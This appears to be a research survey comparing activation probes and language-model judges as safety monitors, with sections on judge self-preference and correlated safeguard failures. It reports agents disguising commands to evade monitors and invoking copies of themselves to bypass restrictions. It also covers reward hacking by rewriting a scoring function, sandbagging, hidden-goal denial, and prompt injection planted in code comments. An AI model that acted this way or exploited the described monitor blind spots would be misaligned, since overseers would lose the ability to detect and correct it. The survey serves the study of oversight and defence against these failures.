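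The full polynomial improved F1 only slightly on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many disguised ones. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct, on a scale up to 100. It rose from 88.03 to 88.86 on Gemma-3-27B and from 86.70 to 88.05 on gpt-oss-20b, and barely changed on Qwen3-30B. But the linear probes scored 10 to 12 points higher on held-out prompts from the training collection than on the test set, so better training data looks more promising than a more complex formula.

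Larger datasets can also make a more complex probe worthwhile. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes a probe for Reflection AI's Beam model that updates a running summary of the conversation at each token. The probe was trained on over a million labelled chunks of agent sessions, each a single request, action or explanation. With 10,000 chunks, it was no better than a probe that treats every token separately, but it gained more from additional data. Its advantage was in locating the harm within a session, while the leading probes were about equal at deciding whether a session contained any harm.

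This probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3, used as a judge, caught 72.7%, with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. The probe had been trained on this task and policy, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions. But on single requests, all three judges separated harmful from harmless better than the probe at false positive rates below 10%. Of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and the judges at most 0.09%, although the judges scored whole sessions and the probe scored every token.

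### Probes on a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, but the answer doesn't always match it. A model may write that a request is illegal and then fulfil it. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested whether a model's activations predict its answer better than its written reasoning does.

Researchers gave harmful prompts to five open-weight reasoning models and cut the reasoning off after each sentence to see what answer followed. They took the activations at the last token of each sentence, compressed them to 50 numbers and fitted a linear probe to predict whether the answer would be safe. On the 7-billion-parameter model s1.1-7B, the probe's F1 for safe answers was 69 to 74 across three sets of prompts, compared with 52 to 65 for the best text-based method. In a smaller comparison with 60 test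 cases, the probe also beat GPT-4.1, o4-mini and seven graduate students. Students who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

After 30 to 40 sentences of reasoning, probes could predict the answer that came 50 sentences later with an F1 of about 50 to 60. A host could use these predictions to stop a harmful answer before the model begins it, though it would make many mistakes.

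These results support probes less strongly than you would think from the headline numbers. The probe was trained on examples from the model it monitored, while some of the text-based methods were given none. On another model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe had the highest F1 but scored 54 to the best text classifier's 61 on a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. Every prompt was harmful, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the probe would flag ordinary users.

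### Does a probe reach knowledge that the model does not voice?

According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), activations can give a monitor an advantage over the transcript only on secrets like the one in the earlier hidden-goal test. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on eight models with such secrets, all fine-tuned from Qwen3.6-27B to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probes separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 on five models. The AUROC was 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on a model trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics.

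However, a simpler method worked about as well. The researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for their most flexible probe. Even when the models denied being untruthful, their token probabilities contained much of the evidence that they had been, so a developer may not need a probe to detect it.

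The same study tested probes on false answers that Chinese models give to politically sensitive questions. The AUROC was at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. This is weaker evidence for hidden knowledge, because the labels came from a Claude model that had read the answers. A judge without the same censorship could have caught these falsehoods from the text.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) had earlier found much worse results on 13 models, including versions of seven of the eight that Hollinsworth and colleagues used. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Chance is 0.5. One probe scored 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, but 0.52 when the model had been trained to lie. Another fell from 0.81 to 0.65. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell only to 0.75 for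 both probes, so part of the problem was the thresholds, which the researchers had set using ordinary conversations.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used far more varied training data and probes that read six layers instead of one, which may explain their better results. Even so, a low score from a probe is poor evidence that a model is honest. Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. When Cooney and colleagues reran a well-known deception probe from 2025, they found that its code set the threshold incorrectly. Fixing this lowered the share of lies caught at a 1% false positive rate from at least 96% to 73%.

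Other experiments measure how much a monitor gains from reading the monitored model's own activations. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model that had read the same question. Across all questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage, because the models usually succeeded and failed on the same questions. On questions where the models' results differed, a model's own activations were about 5% better for factual questions and no better for mathematics.

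In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) compared monitors trained on a model's original forward pass with monitors trained on a replay of the same text through the same model, with different formatting or an added system prompt. The monitors, small trained additions to the model's own layers, had to detect whether a user's hint had changed the model's answer. Access to the original computation improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative, though it helped more on questions where rewording changed the model's behaviour. Every monitor used the monitored model's weights, so the experiment does not measure how much those weights contribute. It suggests that a developer who can't attach a probe to the live model loses little monitoring performance by running the text through a copy afterwards.

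### Limits that come from the monitored model

A probe can use only what the monitored model represents. If the model doesn't recognise that a request is harmful, its activations may be no different from those for a harmless one, and better pooling won't help. This matters more when the model can do each step of a task well without recognising the task's purpose than when it is too confused to give useful help. In the first case, a more capable judge might recognise the purpose from the same text. In line with this, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that all their probes did far worse on the smallest model in each family.

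What a model represents also depends on the situation. The researchers trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. Their probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials to users on a free plan, with whom the model behaved normally. They suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is talking with free-plan users. Similarly, for the model that did badly at mathematics on purpose, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. A developer who tests a model only in situations where its fault is inactive could therefore miss the fault even if the probe works.

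The other limit is that only the provider can put a probe on a closed model. A customer could instead run an open-weight model over the same text and train a probe on its activations. Ashuach and colleagues' results suggest that this could work for whatever the two models represent in similar ways, but the probe would miss secrets in the closed model's weights. The customer would also have to run a second language model on every exchange, and could simply ask that model for a verdict instead.

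## Using a language model as judge, from the same weights to unrelated ones

A judge needs only the text of an exchange, so a customer of a closed model can run one as easily as the model's owner can. Its builder must decide whether to fine-tune it, what text to give it, whether to have it review that text in a fresh context, and which model lineage to use.

### Prompted and fine-tuned judges

A prompted judge is an ordinary language model with written instructions about what to look for. The operator can change the policy by editing the instructions, and needs labelled examples only to set the threshold and check the results. The scores can be coarse, though. If the judge answers with a whole number from 0 to 10, the operator has only about ten possible thresholds, and it's possible that none of them gives a low enough false positive rate. An operator who can see the judge's token probabilities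 can use them to compute finer scores.

A fine-tuned judge learns from labelled examples. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 exchanges, half of them unsafe, to predict one of two labels as its next token. The judge's score is the probability of the "unsafe" label relative to the "safe" one. The judge gives no reason for its verdict, and if the policy changes, it has to be retrained on newly labelled examples.

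### What the judge reads

A judge that sees only the user's request can stop requests that no model should fulfil, but the request alone doesn't show whether the model will comply. Guan and colleagues tested this on 1,250 attempts by a small Qwen reasoning model, which had answered some of the prompts safely on one attempt and harmfully on another. Given only the prompt, two judges did no better than chance at predicting which replies would be harmful (AUROC 0.50 and 0.51). When the judges also saw the reasoning that the model wrote before each reply, they reached 0.67 and 0.65.

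Reading activations instead of that reasoning made little difference. The best probe trained on a larger Qwen model's activations over the same text reached 0.70. But among replies to the same prompt, the judges ranked harmful replies above safe ones more reliably (0.71 and 0.80) than any probe did (at most 0.61). Access to the reasoning seems to have mattered more than the type of monitor.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The paper behind it, *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes a way to get more reasoning to monitor. The developer asks the model follow-up questions and passes the reasoning behind its answers to a separate monitor, which makes the decision.

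If the monitored model is an agent, the judge also needs to see the agent's tool calls and their results, because the agent's closing message may not mention a file it deleted or a test it switched off. But any text in the transcript, whether from a user, a web page or the agent itself, could be there to sway the judge, so the judge should be instructed to treat the whole transcript as material for review and not follow any orders in it.

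### What a judge gains over a probe, and what it can lose

Unlike a probe, a judge isn't limited to what the monitored model represents. It can also write down why it flagged an exchange, which saves a human reviewer time, although the written reason may not be what determined the score.

These advantages shrink if the judge is much weaker than the model it watches. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely a model's ability to judge answers follows its ability to produce them. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families answered questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Each then compared its own answers with those of seven other models, and the researchers counted the cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. The correlation between answering accuracy and judging accuracy was 0.80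 for mathematics, 0.71 for general knowledge and 0.90 for programming. A judge that couldn't have written a piece of code is therefore more likely to miss a fault in it, including a deliberate one.

Recognising harm, such as instructions for a crime, often takes less skill than finding a subtle bug. A small judge can therefore be good at detecting misuse and still be a poor check on a strong coding agent.

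Even a skilled judge can't detect a lie if the text contains no evidence of it, as in the hidden-goal test described earlier. If the judge has the same weights as the lying model, those weights could in principle contain information about the goal, but the judge would still have to disclose it.

### Four probes and two judges on the same replies

Most comparisons of probes with judges train the two on different data. Guan and colleagues came closer to a fair test by using the same 20,000 examples to train four probes on Qwen2.5-32B's activations and to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B as a judge. They also tested a second judge, the 4-billion-parameter version of the guard model Qwen3Guard, without further training. The test set contained 346 harmful and 483 safe replies from Qwen2.5-32B to two well-known jailbreaks.

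In the table, the last two columns are for thresholds that the researchers set to flag 5% of safe replies.

| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful replies missed | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean | 0.982 | 1.4% | 19.0% |
| Probe, last token | 0.972 | 4.6% | 10.4% |
| Probe, maximum of rolling means | 0.971 | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Probe, attention | 0.965 | 3.2% | 14.5% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.995 | 1.7% | 6.2% |
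| Qwen3Guard as judge | 0.996 | 3.2% | 5.6% |

The small gap in AUROC matters at a fixed threshold. The probes flagged two to four times as many safe replies as the researchers intended, while both judges came close to the target. At thresholds meant to flag only 1% of safe replies, the rolling-mean probe and the fine-tuned judge each missed 7.2% of harmful replies, but the probe flagged 6.8% of safe replies, compared with 0.2% for the judge.

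The researchers set these thresholds using only 51 safe replies. Each reply is about 2% of that sample, so a 5% target allows two false alarms and a 1% target allows none. Some of the probes' excess false alarms may therefore be due to chance, but the judges' thresholds were set on the same 51 replies and kept false alarm rates closer to the targets.

The ranking is less clear when the monitor has to flag a reply while the model is still writing it. The researchers checked each reply every 32 characters and counted a false alarm if a safe reply's score crossed the threshold at any check.

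| Monitor | Harmful replies missed | Median position of first alarm | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean | 9.2% | 29% of the way through | 8.1% |
| Probe, last token | 38.2% | 26% | 14.5% |
| Probe, maximum of rolling means | 8.7% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Probe, attention | 17.6% | 15% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 42.5% | 16% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard as judge | 5.2% | 3% | 5.8% |

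Qwen3Guard missed the fewest harmful replies and raised the alarm earliest, but the rolling-mean probe had fewer false alarms. Qwen3Guard's developers built this version for text that is still being written. The fine-tuned judge, which had been nearly perfect on complete replies, was the worst of the six. Its training on only complete replies can't fully explain this, because the probes were also trained only on complete replies. A judge's performance on complete replies is evidently a poor guide to its performance as a live monitor.

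These numbers are less certain than those for complete replies because the test included only 172 safe replies, on which the rolling-mean probe raised three false alarms and Qwen3Guard raised ten. The researchers measured where in the reply each alarm came, but not whether it came before the harmful part, so even an early alarm may have come too late.

Both judges in the study belong to the Qwen family, as does the model they watched, so the study doesn't test unrelated judges. Their higher accuracy is a reason to consider a separately trained judge, but it may depend partly on shared training data, and the study doesn't show whether a Llama or Gemma judge would have done better or worse.

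To use a probe, a customer of a closed model would have to run the model's replies through another model to get activations. The researchers did much the same when they applied the same monitors to replies from two smaller Qwen models, running the text through Qwen2.5-32B to get activations for the probes. On one model, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.962, against 0.968 and 0.978 for the judges. On the other, a reasoning model, the best probe had 0.887, against 0.955 and 0.916, even though the probe's input included the model's reasoning and the judges' did not. A customer in this position would probably do better with a judge.

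### The same action, inside and outside the conversation

A developer who wants the monitored model to check its own work can simply ask a follow-up question. This is easy to build, and it saves computation because the model has already processed the conversation. Khullar and colleagues measured how much accuracy it costs, using ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and four sets of coding and tool-use tasks:

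- **Code correctness.** The model wrote a patch for a real software problem and rated whether it was correct. The researchers ran the software's tests to find out.
- **Code risk.** They hid a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material that the model reads, among the comments in the code. They kept the patches in which the model had followed it and introduced a security flaw.
- **Everyday computer use.** The model rated the risk of actions in 200 prepared scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails.
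- **Leaking documents.** The model worked as an email assistant under threat of replacement and could forward confidential files to outsiders.

The researchers had a model rate the same action in three settings. In the baseline, the action appeared in a fresh context as something a user had submitted. In the second, the model rated the action in the same turn in which it had produced it. In the third, it rated the action in the next turn, in answer to a follow-up question.

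On code correctness, AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 with a follow-up question and 0.89 in the same turn. This means the chance of rating a random failing patch above a random passing one rose from 1% to 8% and 11%, respectively. Ratings increased more for incorrect patches than for correct ones, which is worse than a uniform increase because an operator could correct for that by moving the threshold.

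The effect on a decision can be larger than one would expect from the change in AUROC. In one setting, a model became five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a prompt injection. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing real documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the disclosure was its own earlier turn. Reversals in the other direction also happened, but five to ten times less often.

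The bias depends on the shared conversation and hardly at all on the stated author. In a fresh context, average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale, whether the researchers named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author of the patch.

To test whether the follow-up question was just a worse prompt, the researchers placed one model's patches in another model's earlier turn. AUROC stayed at 0.99, so on code the bias depended mostly on the model having actually written the patch. On the prepared computer-use scenarios, however, ratings also shifted for actions the model had not produced.

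This makes the fault easy to miss in testing. Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote, where self-review can look as good as review in a fresh context. They may then choose a threshold that lets through far more than they expect. To find the problem, they have to test the model on actions it has just taken.

More reasoning before the verdict didn't consistently help. The remedy is to copy the transcript into a new conversation, which requires little more than repeating the computation. Khullar and colleagues studied mostly short tasks, and the bias may be larger or smaller after an agent has worked for hours. They also point out that the result resembles collusion, though it can arise in a model that has no intention of protecting itself.

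### Do models favour their own answers?

Starting a fresh context removes the model's earlier turn, but the model keeps the same style and opinions. Researchers studying self-preference test whether a model used as a judge favours text it wrote, even when nothing in the conversation identifies the author. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) made the idea prominent. It reported that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text, and that fine-tuning could make its recognition nearly perfect.

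A model might prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen and colleagues tested this using questions with checkable answers. When only one of two answers to a mathematics problem was right and the strongest Qwen and Llama models preferred their own, they were correct at least about 95% of the time. But when a model's own answer was wrong and the other was right, stronger models chose their own more often than weaker ones did. In such cases, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge.

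These figures seem to show a harmful bias in exactly the models that an operator would want as judges. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer another explanation. A model that got a question wrong is probably bad at judging answers to that question, whoever wrote them. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from a different model and measured the difference

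$$\Delta = s(o_J, o_R) - s(o_K, o_R).$$

Here $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for the first answer over the second, $o_J$ is the judge's own wrong answer, $o_K$ is the other model's wrong answer, and $o_R$ is the better answer that the judge compares with each of them. If $\Delta$ is zero, the judge favors its own wrong answer no more than the other model's.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. In the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, none remained. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to vote for their own inferior summary than for another model's, although GPT-5, not people, labeled which summary was inferior.

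Some self-preference remained in large models after the correction. On general knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62% of its votes on average, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, the difference was 23 points. Each figure is based on fewer than 60 questions. The correction also weakens the case for having judges reason before the verdict. Chen and colleagues found that this made judges favour their own mistakes less, but Roytburg and colleagues found the benefit inconsistent, and some Qwen models became worse.

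### Do models favour their relatives?

An operator who replaces the monitored model with a sibling avoids self-preference in the strict sense, but the sibling may still be lenient. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers to 596 prompts from nine models, had three trained people rate each answer, and had the same nine models rate them too. They then fitted each judge's rating with

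$$\text{rating} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,\mathbf{1}[\text{own}] + \lambda_F\,\mathbf{1}[\text{family}] + \eta_d + \varepsilon.$$

$S$ is the average human rating, $\delta_j$ accounts for a judge that gives every model high scores, and $\beta_j$ is how closely the judge's scores follow the human ratings. $\gamma_j$ is the bonus for the judge's own answers, and $\lambda_F$ is the bonus for answers from other models in its family. The remaining terms are a constant, an adjustment for the quality being rated (such as helpfulness), and random error.

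The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. GPT and Claude judges also overrated answers from related models, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. The self-preference was about 0.02 on a scale where most average ratings lay between 0.90 and 1. That is enough to change the order of two closely matched models but would rarely change a verdict on whether an answer is dangerous.

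Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a family preference in all four of the open-weight families they tested, Llama included. No judge rated its own answers. They measured the preference by comparing how different judges treat the same family's answers:

$$\text{lift}_f = P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f),$$

where $P(j,f)$ is the average share of support that a judge from family $j$ gives to answers from family $f$ when they compete with another family's.

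Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers confuses bias with quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% support and other families' answers 46%, an apparent bias of 16 points. But the other judges gave Qwen's answers 54%, so the real lift was about 8 points. The Yi judge seemed unbiased because it supported Yi's answers about as much as other families' answers. But the other judges gave Yi's answers only 42%, so its lift was also about 8 points. Across the four families, the lift ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

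Familiarity may account for much of this. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per token, as text from other families. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though this doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect.

All these experiments measured the quality of answers, mostly by comparing two at a time. A safety monitor usually rates one exchange against a policy, and it is unknown how much of the bias carries over to that task. If every exchange comes from the same monitored model, the operator can correct for a constant bias toward related models by lowering the flagging threshold by the same amount. The bias matters more if one judge monitors several models with a single threshold, because it would then be more lenient with the models related to it. It would also matter if the bias were larger for harmful answers than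 for harmless ones, which none of this work has measured.

A judge that shares the model's weights can still be good at spotting misuse, as Gemini 2.5 Flash was in Kramár and colleagues' test, though that test included no unrelated judge. A related judge might overlook the same cases as the model, favour its style, or deliberately cover for it, and these are separate risks.

### Judges in practice

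OpenAI has used its strongest available models to watch its own coding agents. In March 2026, it described a monitor that ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and covered 99.9% of the agents' traffic inside the company. The monitor read everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and written reasoning. Human reviewers received the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

The monitor found agents disguising commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI reported no real case of sabotage, scheming or hidden ability. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported independently, as well as other cases. Matching the employees' reports is encouraging but an easy test, because employees are unlikely to notice an agent that hides its misbehaviour well.

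The arrangement relies on a new model to report on agents that run on the same model or a closely related one. OpenAI's staff acknowledged the risk of collusion but judged that using the most capable monitors was worth that risk for now, partly because most of the misbehaviour they saw came from agents that went too far to finish a task. They also ran several monitors over each session, including older models. An older model is less capable, and one from the same company is still related to the agents, so it provides only some of the independence of an outside judge.

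METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, faced a similar choice when it had to examine about 1,300 transcripts after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It delegated much of the reading to AI. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, quote METR's warning that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would "often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. Sol may favor models related to it, or it may accept whatever any transcript says. We can't tell which from METR's remark, because it includes no comparison with an unrelated model on the same transcripts.

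Hall and Thompson then tested AI auditors on agent transcripts that METR had collected and human reviewers had labelled. The auditors included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false positive rate, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating to get a high score on a task) and about 80% of the sandbagging (a model hiding what it can do).

Some of these cases were easy. In one, OpenAI's o3 changed the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass, and explained the plan in its written reasoning. Every auditor identified this as cheating. In most of the sandbagging cases, researchers had told a model to underperform and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different traces.

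The researchers concluded that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is but not yet suitable where an operator must catch nearly every case. A little arithmetic shows why these two jobs differ. If an auditor flags a share $q$ of all transcripts and its miss rate $m$ and false positive rate $f$ are known, the share that really contain misbehaviour is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{1 - m - f}.$$

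If the auditor misses 20% of misbehaviour, has a false positive rate $f$ of 5% and flags 6.5% of transcripts, then $p$ is 2%. The operator has a usable estimate even though only about a quarter of the flags are real and a fifth of the misbehaviour went unflagged. But the estimate is sensitive to $f$. If the true false positive rate on new transcripts were 6%, the same flag rate would give a $p$ of about 0.7%.

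Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label any of the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that both models would have complied with different wording, but they kept METR's original instructions so that the results would be comparable. Because a judge can refuse and a probe can't, an operator who uses a judge has to decide in advance whether an exchange it won't rate should go ahead, stop or wait for human review.

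## Measuring whether safeguards miss the same cases

An operator who doesn't trust one monitor can add a second. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same cases, and their separate miss rates don't show that.

### The joint miss rate

If two safeguards check the same harmful cases and miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of them, the share that both miss is

$$m_{12} = m_1 m_2 + r\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

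Here $r$ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one safeguard is equally likely to miss a case whether or not the other misses it, and positive if they tend to miss the same cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that people who recommend stacking safeguards usually assume $r$ is near zero because the safeguards look different, without measuring it.

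The assumption matters a great deal. The table shows what happens when each safeguard misses 5% of harmful cases.

| Correlation $r$ | Cases both miss | Share of the first safeguard's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 62% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.3, both safeguards miss the same case almost seven times as often as they would if they were independent. The second safeguard is still worth having, since it catches two thirds of what the first misses.

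$r$ can also be moderate when the overlap is complete. If one safeguard misses 5% of cases and the other misses 20%, including all of the first one's misses, the second catches nothing the first one misses. Yet $r$ is only 0.46, because the correlation can't reach 1 when the miss rates differ. Reporting the joint miss rate alongside $r$ is therefore safer.

### Overlap with the model and overlap between monitors

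The formula can describe either the monitored model and a monitor or two monitors. In the first case, the model "misses" when it complies with a harmful request, and harm gets through only if the monitor also misses that exchange. Karne's finding that mild wording gets requests past both the model and a probe is an example of this overlap.

A monitor can miss many of the same cases as the model it monitors but few of the same cases as another monitor. So a low correlation between a probe's errors and a judge's errors doesn't show that the probe catches the cases the model gets wrong.

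Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the results of seven safeguards with each other and with those of the model running alone. They tested each safeguard on the same 800 prompts, which an automated attack had produced against Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model. Two safeguards, a filter for improbable text and a probe on an early layer, had a correlation of 1 with each other and with the unprotected model, because neither blocked a single prompt. Without the unprotected model for comparison, the researchers could have mistaken this inactivity for a shared weakness. A guard model blocked 786 of the 800 prompts, and its results had a correlation of only 0.07 with the unprotected model's.

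### Programs that failed together

Software engineers had the same problem decades earlier with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the computer uses the answer that most versions give. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Each of 27 students at two universities wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and every program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million further tests.

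Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Programs written at different universities also often failed on the same test. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle errors in geometry. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees.

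Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies. Among 48 programs that passed the initial tests, they found 429 joint failures, where 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs written by the same agent system failed on exactly the same tests, as did 87 of 158 pairs written by different systems. Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, largely because the other two could outvote an occasional very bad program.

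### Why hard inputs make independent safeguards look related

Two safeguards can miss the same cases without any shared flaw, simply because some cases are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee put this in mathematical form for software. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a program written to the specification fails on it. The chance that two separately written programs both fail on a random input is then

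$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others.

Differences in how hard attacks are to catch can make two monitors' misses strongly correlated, even if the monitors have nothing else in common. Suppose every monitor catches the easiest 90% of attacks, and each independently misses half of the remaining 10%. Each monitor then misses 5% of all attacks, and both miss 2.5%, ten times the rate expected if all their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses is 0.47.

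Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs that people write using two different methods, $A$ and $B$:

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and joint failures are rarer than independence would predict. This is a theoretical reason to pair monitors that work differently, such as a probe and a judge. Replacing one company's judge with another's changes the weights, but the same inputs may still be hard.

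Difficulty explained much of the overlap in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment. When they attacked the unprotected model twice, using the same method with different random choices, the two sets of successes had a correlation of 0.62. When they attacked each safeguard separately, no pair overlapped measurably more than that. Adjusting for how easily the unprotected model produced each kind of harm removed 71% of the correlation between safeguards other than the guard model. On a second, better-protected model, the adjustment removed only 34%, so the share due to difficulty has to be measured for each system. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) tried to separate difficulty from other causes of overlap in a similar way for rule-based and language-model checks on agents' actions, but concluded that its data could not settle the question.

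### Language models make many of the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 349 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. Across 71 models on another leaderboard, it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

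After the researchers adjusted for accuracy and other model characteristics, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 7 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 2 points more often on the second. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on the first leaderboard, the only one with architecture data. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

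These percentages can't be used as $r$ in the joint-miss formula. They measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. If the only possible verdicts are "safe" and "harmful", two monitors that are both wrong always agree.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy. The adjustment is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time, independently, will both be right on 81% of questions. Their measure, called CAPA, is

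$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o \mid x)\,p_2(o \mid x).$$

$D$ is the set of questions, and $p_1(o \mid x)$ is the probability that the first model gives to option $o$ on question $x$. $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the models agree if each picks an answer according to its own probabilities. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the chance that two independent models would agree if they had the same accuracies as these two and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than that independent pair would.

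The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. If the trend continues, an unrelated judge will offer less protection as models improve.

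Both teams also had models judge other models' answers, which is closer to what a monitor does. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would make the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

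### How much a different developer helps

Three studies reported correlations that do fit the formula. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the errors of 15 models on two sets of questions. The table's last column applies each pair of correlations to two monitors that each miss 5% of harmful cases.

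| Source | $r$ within a family | $r$ across families | Joint misses, within and across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.3% and 2.1% |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.8% and 1.9% |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 2.8% and 2.4% |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2.2% and 2.1% |

In the most favourable row, choosing a judge from another family removes about a third of the joint misses. In the other rows it removes far less, and every result is far from the 0.25% expected if misses were independent. Each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

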